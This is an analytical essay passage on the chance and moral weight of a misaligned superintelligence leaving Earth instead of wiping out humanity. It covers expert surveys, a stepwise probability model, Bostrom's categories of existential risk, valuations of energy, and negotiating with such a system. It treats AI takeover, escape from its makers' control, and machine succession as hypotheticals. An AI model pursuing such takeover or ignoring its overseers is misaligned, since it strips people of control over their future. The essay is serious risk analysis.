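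In 2022, the median respondent gave "extremely bad" outcomes a 5 per cent chance. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors report that 68 per cent of respondents to the 2023 survey thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of that 68 per cent, 48 per cent still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and reports the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Globaia gives the median researcher's p(doom) in that survey as 10 per cent, double the 2023 figure, with no date by which the catastrophe would happen.

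The "more or less neutral" answer rates how good the future is, whatever the cause, so it doesn't single out futures in which an AI leaves. A respondent might choose it because they expect AI to be a modest technology, or because they expect great benefits and great harms to cancel out. Respondents who did have an AI's departure in mind could rate that outcome anywhere from good to extremely bad, depending on what they had hoped for or feared.

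In *AI Impacts Survey*, his commentary on the 2023 results, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that expecting a middling or neutral outcome "makes little sense." This is plausible if a superintelligence stays on Earth, since human life would be unlikely to remain about as good as before with something so powerful present. Its departure is one of the few ways that could happen. But even respondents who agree with Mowshowitz may have given the neutral answer some probability without thinking of departure.

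Another question in the 2023 survey asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median of 1,321 answers was 5 per cent, while the mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave much higher numbers. A departure that didn't restrict people wouldn't count, but one that left behind a guard to enforce a permanent ban on computers probably would, so the same answer may combine extinction with a form of being left alone.

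Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the mean answer was 50.5 per cent. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, put it at 0.38 per cent.

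The format of the question may matter even more for an unfamiliar event. In a 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when respondents had to give a percentage, and about 750,000 times lower when they had to give one chance in some number. A survey that asked for the chance of departure as a percentage might get 2 or 3 per cent mainly because people commonly write those small numbers.

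### Asking about departure directly

A prediction market could list possible reasons why AI turned out well, including "the AI left," and let people bet on them. The price of that option would be the probability of departure given a good outcome, so one would have to multiply it by the chance of a good outcome to get the probability of both. Traders who regard departure as a bad outcome would bet against it even if they expected it to happen. A long list of explanations also encourages people to give each one a few per cent, including those they would never have thought of.

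Bets on the fate of humanity also have the problem that no one could collect the winnings if everyone died. One online market avoids this by paying out on the median answer in the AI Impacts survey, but that makes it a forecast of researchers' answers, and the survey has no question about a superintelligence leaving humanity.

A better question would describe events that outsiders could check. One example is "By 2060, will an AI system have moved most of its computers off the Earth and ignored its makers for five years, while AI has killed fewer than 1 per cent of people?" Forecasters could agree on the answer even if they disagreed about the system's motives. The question would not distinguish an indifferent system from one that departed out of respect for human independence, and it would not cover anything that went wrong after 2060.

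### Building an estimate from steps

Anyone who needs a number now can break the outcome into steps and estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

1. Somebody builds a misaligned superintelligence that people can't stop.
2. It moves most of its activity away from the Earth.
3. It spares people and the sunlight, air and farmland they need.
4. The situation lasts, with no later system and no change of plan that ends it.

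The numbers below are an illustration, not a forecast. The last column shows how the overall probability changes when one step moves from its low to its high value while the others stay at their central values. With every step at its central value, the overall probability is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent.

| Step | Low | Central | High | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned superintelligence | 20% | 40% | 80% | 0.4% to 1.6% |
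| Leaves the Earth | 30% | 50% | 90% | 0.5% to 1.4% |
| Spares people and what they need | 5% | 20% | 70% | 0.2% to 2.8% |
| The situation lasts | 10% | 20% | 50% | 0.4% to 2.0% |

The two takeover figures above, 22 and 37 per cent, are a reasonable starting point for the first step. They need adjusting, because they include systems that govern people and may exclude systems that only leave. Expectations of what AI can do are also rising. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel surveyed in spring 2026 expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than it had expected nine months earlier.

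Forecasters have given the second step less attention. The abundance of energy in space is a reason to assign it a high probability. But a system could expand into space and still keep most of its activity on Earth for years, and the estimate should count only systems that actually relocate there.

Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from the third step, where the wide range reflects a real disagreement. If we use Greenblatt's 85 per cent for a slight motive and his 15 per cent for its failure, 72 per cent of systems spare people's lives. If we instead use 12.5 per cent for the motive, the middle of the commenter's range, only 11 per cent do. Some of those systems would keep people in shelters instead of preserving the Earth. If half of them did, the lower figure would fall to about 5 per cent.

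An estimate for a strictly indifferent system has to be lower still, because it excludes cases where the system cares slightly about people. Such a system could spare people only for an outside reason, such as a deal with aliens who care about them, or because it could fully meet its goal without touching the Earth. The commenter gives all such deals together a probability of between 6 and 11 per cent.

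The fourth step can matter more than the third, because its probability is close to zero if laboratories never stop building superintelligences. Someone who asks only whether a system will ever leave in peace can drop this step, which raises the central estimate from 0.8 to 4 per cent.

The steps also affect one another. A system that needs an enormous amount of energy is more likely to go to space and less likely to leave the Earth its sunlight, so a forecaster who raises the second figure for that reason should lower the third. Multiplying separate guesses about AI systems in general would leave out this connection, so it helps to estimate each step for the kind of system that would have passed the earlier ones.

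## Deciding whether the outcome counts as a risk

People disagree about how bad this outcome is, so they could disagree about how much to worry even if they knew its exact probability. The disagreement is clearest in the most favourable case, where nobody dies and the system leaves Earth its sunlight, posts no guard and never comes back. But it keeps the rest of the universe for good, so people can never settle anywhere else.

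### People now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) distinguishes a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of existing people, from an impersonal one, which also counts everyone who might exist later. From the person-affecting perspective, the favourable case looks close to harmless, because hardly anyone alive today would have travelled to another star anyway.

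Existing people would still miss out on the help a superintelligence could have given them. Bostrom assumes that they have about 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, if it goes well, could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the superintelligence leaves, people still have their 40 years, and about 170,000 people still die every day. They are no worse off than if no one had built a superintelligence, but each loses more than 1,300 years of life expectancy compared with a world where it stayed and helped.

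Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Launching gives people longer lives on average as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent. The model has only two results, success and death, but it is easy to add departure. If *a* is the chance of an aligned system and *d* the chance of a harmless departure, launching raises life expectancy when

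1400*a* + 40*d* > 40

If departures never happen, *a* has to be above 2.9 per cent. If half of all launches end in departure, *a* only has to be above 1.4 per cent, because those launches leave everyone as well off as they were before.

These thresholds are not advice, because the calculation counts only years of life and Bostrom treats the person-affecting perspective as one lens among several. Existing people also care about their children and about whether humanity has a future, though it is hard to tell how much. Governments plan nuclear waste storage for centuries ahead, but they spend far more on people who can vote. If someone alive now hopes above all that humanity will reach the stars, a superintelligence's departure would end that hope, and this loss counts even from a person-affecting perspective.

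### Control of the future

The favourable case looks worse if human control is what matters. People run their own lives and planet about as well as they do now, but they have no say over anything beyond Earth. If Sparrow is right about domination, even their control of Earth is insecure, because the system could later interfere.

Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning pioneer and Turing Award winner, is less troubled by limits on human control. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that most people already have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons or nation states. He thinks people should work towards local goals, such as their family's, and asks how much control one species on one planet should have over the future. The favourable case would fit his view fairly well, since it leaves people in charge of their local affairs.

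Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argues that people may be deeply confused about what is worth having, so they should preserve their ability to learn what is valuable and to act on it. A superintelligence's departure permanently removes much of that ability. If people conclude in ten thousand years that they ought to fill the galaxy with life, or leave it untouched, they will be unable to do either.

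Bostrom also quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases our duties to the future on loyalty to a shared human project. This project includes a more just and peaceful society, the search for knowledge, and artistic traditions. Most of it could continue on one planet, so the favourable case seems a fairly mild loss on Adams's view.

### Bostrom's types of existential risk

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, introduced the idea of existential risk, which puts a permanent and drastic loss of potential alongside extinction. He divided such disasters into four types, using "posthumanity" for a stage of development far beyond present human abilities:

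- Bang: intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, whether accidental or deliberate.
- Crunch: human life continues in some form, but it can never develop into posthumanity.
- Shriek: some form of posthumanity arises, but it is an extremely narrow part of what is possible and desirable.
- Whimper: a posthuman civilisation arises, then gradually and irreversibly loses almost everything people value.

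Turchin and Denkenberger call the AI that ignores humanity a "shriek". Bostrom's original paper gives them some support, since it lists a flawed superintelligence that takes over and pursues faulty goals among the shrieks. But a shriek requires some form of posthumanity. If the machines don't count as humanity's successors, and a guard stops people from developing advanced technology, "crunch" fits better. One of Bostrom's examples of a crunch is a world government that permanently halts technological progress.

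Without a guard, people could still transform themselves on Earth, so the favourable case isn't a crunch. It is a shriek only if posthuman life on a single planet is an extremely narrow part of what would be desirable. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody can identify shrieks without knowing what is desirable. He considers the possibility that a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people now alive. If so, even a smooth transition to posthumanity would be a disaster if it came eighty years from now, when most of them would be dead. The superintelligence's departure could then count as an existential catastrophe if it set medicine back by eighty years, even if everything went well afterwards.

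By 2013 Bostrom had replaced the four types with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination, and had defined "humanity" as all intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include the departed system. Under that definition humanity has not stagnated, because a civilisation of superintelligent machines would have reached technological maturity, close to the greatest possible control over nature. The remaining possibility is flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches maturity but permanently wastes most of its potential. Bostrom's example is a future of machines without consciousness, wealthy but with nobody to enjoy the wealth. If the machines in the asteroid belt live well, their expansion might not be a catastrophe.

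The favourable case also reveals a tension within the 2013 paper. Bostrom describes existential risks as having at least "crushing" severity, meaning death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. In this case nobody dies and nobody's life gets worse, but humanity's potential shrinks enormously. The problem doesn't arise in ordinary usage, which leaves out lost potential. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, notes that writers more often use "existential risk" to mean the death of our species.

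### How much one star is worth

Whether the lost potential is "drastic" depends on how value grows with resources. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. It could have up to 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts if it kept all of Earth's sunlight, or 3.8 × 10²⁶ if it had the whole Sun. Suppose that value depends only on energy, and call the improvement from today's level to the whole Sun the possible gain. If value rises in proportion to energy, the share of the gain that people keep with *E* watts is

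(*E* − 2 × 10¹³) / (3.8 × 10²⁶ − 2 × 10¹³)

If value rises with the logarithm of energy use, each tenfold increase in energy adds the same amount of value. Going from today's use to all of Earth's sunlight takes 3.9 tenfold increases, and going from today's use to the Sun's whole output takes 13.3. People left with only Earth's sunlight would therefore get 3.9/13.3, or about 30 per cent, of the possible gain in value.

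| Energy available to people | Gain kept, if value is proportional | Gain kept, if value is logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Today's use | None | None |
| All of Earth's sunlight | Less than a billionth | 30% |
| A millionth of the Sun's output | A millionth | 55% |
| The whole Sun | All | All |

The proportional view suits someone who counts lives, since twice the energy can support twice as many people equally well. Bostrom assumed in 2013 that two similar lives are twice as valuable as one. He estimated that a billion people living on Earth for another billion years would amount to at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length, or about 10¹⁸ years of life, and that the reachable universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life. On these figures, people who keep only the Earth keep about one part in 10¹⁶ of the possible years of life.

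The logarithmic view suits a fixed number of people who grow richer, because a second fortune improves a life less than the first. It doesn't suit a mind running on a computer, because, as Bostrom points out, the amount of life available to such a mind is proportional to the resources it controls. Someone now alive who hoped to live as such a mind for billions of years would lose nearly everything, even on a person-affecting view.

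The 30 per cent figure also depends on favourable assumptions. If people could use only a hundredth of Earth's sunlight, because forests and oceans needed the rest, they would keep about 15 per cent of the gain. If we compared the Earth with a hundred billion stars instead of one, they would keep about 16 per cent. But someone who thinks ten times today's energy would be enough for anybody will see no loss.

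The calculation ignores freedom, fairness and anything that happens later. It also can't compare a departure with extinction on the logarithmic view, because zero has no logarithm. Its most important omission is the happiness or suffering of the machines. They would have about two billion times as much energy as people, so if each watt produced only a billionth as much happiness in them as in people, their total happiness would still be about twice as great. If they suffered instead, their suffering could outweigh everything good on Earth. Anyone who counts all experience equally should therefore care more about what the machines experience, if they experience anything, than about what happens to people.

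### Machines as heirs

Some AI researchers welcome a future that belongs to machines. In his *Scientific American* essay, Schmidhuber wrote that humans will play no significant role in spreading intelligence through the cosmos, and added, "But that's OK." He sees human civilisation as an important step, though not the last, on the universe's path towards higher complexity. People could try to join in by uploading their minds, but he expects they would have to change beyond recognition to compete.

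Sutton argued to Patel that succession is inevitable because humanity has no unified view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He regards the change as one of the universe's great stages, after the formation of stars, planets and life, and thinks people should be proud of it. He says we can choose whether to regard the machines as our offspring.

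The journalist David A. Price calls people with such views the "cheerful apocalyptics", according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* describes this as a niche position with influential believers, including Google co-founder Larry Page.

Patel accepted all four steps of Sutton's argument but, unlike Sutton, was not reassured by them. If we learned that the next generation of humans would be Nazis, he said, we would worry about handing them power even though they were our descendants. He thinks it is reasonable to give AI good values, much as parents do with children, without planning its whole life. This seems right, because even if some machine will inherit the universe, people may still have some influence over which machine it is.

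A singleton that used every star to calculate pi would be a disappointing heir even by Schmidhuber's standard, because he expects an "incredibly diverse variety" of AIs with conflicting goals, competing and cooperating in ways nobody can yet imagine. Someone who welcomes succession therefore has to know something about the departed system first, and in the asteroid story nobody ever learns what the system is doing. If it turned out to be a worthy heir, its departure would be gentler than most forms of succession, since people would keep the Earth.

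On moral uncertainty, Bostrom argues that if we are unsure whether something would be bad but sure that it wouldn't be good, we have reason to prevent it. This doesn't resolve the disagreement, because Schmidhuber would deny that we can be sure it wouldn't be good.

### Four practical stances

Anyone making a list of AI outcomes has to classify this case before philosophers agree on it. The simplest choice is to count it as survival, which matches the common use of "existential risk" and works well for estimating how many people will die. But the outcome would still count as survival if a guard banned computers and kept everyone on Earth until the brightening Sun made the planet uninhabitable, perhaps a billion years from now. The label therefore doesn't help anyone choose between futures in which people survive.

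Counting departure as a failure takes the lost potential into account, and a laboratory whose system has escaped would naturally judge it that way. But it also puts departure in the same class as extinction. Bostrom's rule of thumb, called maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. If departure counts as an existential catastrophe, then replacing a likely extinction with a likely departure is no improvement under this rule, even though eight billion people would live. Bostrom doesn't intend the rule to be absolute, and he says that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered. A list that counts departure as a failure should therefore also record how bad each failure is.

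Yudkowsky and Soares treat such cases as a distraction. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare studying ever narrower scenarios to playing philosophical games on the deck of the Titanic. They discuss these scenarios mainly to explain why they are unlikely and why most would still be catastrophic. If extinction is as likely as they think, it makes sense to put most of the effort elsewhere. Their argument is a weaker reason to ignore these cases, because people who think AI will simply leave may see no need for precautions, and somebody has to answer them. Yudkowsky, for example, wrote a long reply to the argument that the Solar System is big enough for everyone.

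Ryan Greenblatt suggests in his notes for Redwood Research that, on typical worldviews, what people should do doesn't depend much on whether they expect a misaligned takeover to kill 25 per cent of people or 90 per cent, and that the survivors would be disempowered either way. He is writing about deaths in a takeover, not about an AI's departure, but his reasoning also applies to departure for anyone who values resources in proportion to their quantity. For that person, the difference between keeping only the Earth and going extinct is less than a billionth of what one star offers.

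For people who care only about those now alive, the answer depends on how they value the distant future. Suppose launching a superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 50 per cent chance of leading to a takeover, whose survivors live for 40 years on average, the same as they would have without the launch. The table gives the average number of years per person, first with every year counted equally and then with each year counted 3 per cent less than the one before, the rate Bostrom uses as a medium discount. As in his model, the yearly risk of death stays constant.

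| | Takeover kills 25% | Takeover kills 90% | Never launching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 715 | 702 | 40 |
| Each year counts 3% less | 23 | 17 | 18 |

If every year of life counts equally, Greenblatt's view holds up well, because the chance of a very long life outweighs everything else. With the discount, launching is better than never launching if a takeover kills a quarter of people, but slightly worse if it kills nearly everyone. The odds are invented, but the example shows that the number of survivors can change the decision.

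After a departure, governments would need to know whether the system was likely to go on ignoring them before deciding whether to fire on its collectors or let a laboratory build another superintelligence.

### Indifference as a fallback

If alignment is too hard, developers might aim for a system that leaves people alone. Imagine they could build one that was certain to depart without harming anyone. Their alternative is to attempt alignment, with a probability *p* of success and extinction if they fail. How high *p* would have to be depends on the standard of value:

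- If value is proportional to energy, the attempt is better when *p* is above about one in two billion.
- If only the years of people now alive count, and all count equally, *p* has to be above 2.9 per cent.
- If value is logarithmic, and extinction is as bad as gaining the whole Sun is good, *p* has to be above 65 per cent.

Few people would risk everyone's life at odds of one in two billion, which is a reason to doubt that value is strictly proportional. By the other two standards, a harmless departure could be a reasonable second choice.

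However, nobody knows how to build such a system, and indifference alone wouldn't produce one. Developers would have to give it a lasting commitment to leave Earth its sunlight and let people govern themselves. If they could do that reliably, they could probably give it a better goal.

A more serious argument for indifference concerns attempts at alignment that nearly succeed. Turchin and Denkenberger describe AIs that care about people in the wrong way. One rewires their brains to make them happy, and another keeps them in jail-like conditions so that they don't get hurt. An indifferent system would do such things only if they helped its project. Someone who fears such treatment more than death might therefore prefer an indifferent system, even at a greater risk of extinction.

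Turchin and Denkenberger suggest a different fallback for an AI that ignores humanity, which is to persuade it that preserving people has a small positive utility. This is more promising than indifference because, according to Greenblatt, even a very small motive to preserve people could prevent most deaths from industrial expansion. But the AI would then care somewhat about people, and it might care in the wrong way.

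Developers might also consider making a system impatient. Greenblatt notes that most kinds of impatience make takeover less likely, since the system cares less about later gains and is more willing to accept deals. But if an impatient system did take over, it would be less willing to accept a delay to keep people alive, which would make the takeover deadlier.

Bostrom accepts that one existential catastrophe can be beneficial if it prevents a worse one that would otherwise certainly have happened. That condition rarely holds for someone who is still deciding what to build, because they could also choose not to build a superintelligence. Accepting the lesser catastrophe as a fallback makes more sense for people who can't stop others from building a superintelligence.

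### Dividing the resources by agreement

People might instead negotiate with a misaligned system. Some supporters of faster AI development expect it to prefer this, because war destroys things that both sides want. Suppose the system would win a war with probability *w*, and fighting would cost it a fraction *k* of everything at stake. It then expects *w* − *k* from war, so it has reason to accept any agreement that gives people a share of up to

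1 − *w* + *k*

If the superintelligence has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war and would lose 5 per cent by fighting, people could get as much as 15 per cent. They could get at most a millionth if it is certain to win and would lose only a millionth by fighting.

Even a millionth of the Sun's output is more than two thousand times the sunlight that reaches Earth. On the logarithmic view, it would give people 55 per cent of the possible gain. The system would keep almost everything, so both sides could do well. Someone who values resources in proportion to their quantity would still regard the agreement as a nearly total loss.

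The main difficulty is that people need a large share of the Earth's resources at the start, when the Earth would be most useful to the system for its first factories. A millionth of today's energy supply would support only about 8,000 people at their present average use. At the density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, eight billion people would need around 4 per cent of the Earth's land, and farms now use about a third of it. People could accept a tiny share later, once the system had the Sun, but by then they would have little left to bargain with.

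This also gives the system a reason to break an early agreement. As it grows, it becomes more likely to win a war and war would do it less damage, so the 15 per cent that once made sense becomes too generous. People would need a way to punish it that still worked after it had spread through the asteroid belt, such as a device that could destroy something it valued. The system would also have doubts about people, because humanity doesn't act as a single negotiator, and one government or laboratory could break a promise that all the others meant to keep.

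Even a reliable agreement might leave people worse off than if nobody had built the system, because a side that expects to lose everything in a war has reason to accept almost any offer. Sutton told Patel that changes of this kind should be voluntary, "rather than imposed on people", but an agreement that people sign to avoid extinction is hardly voluntary.
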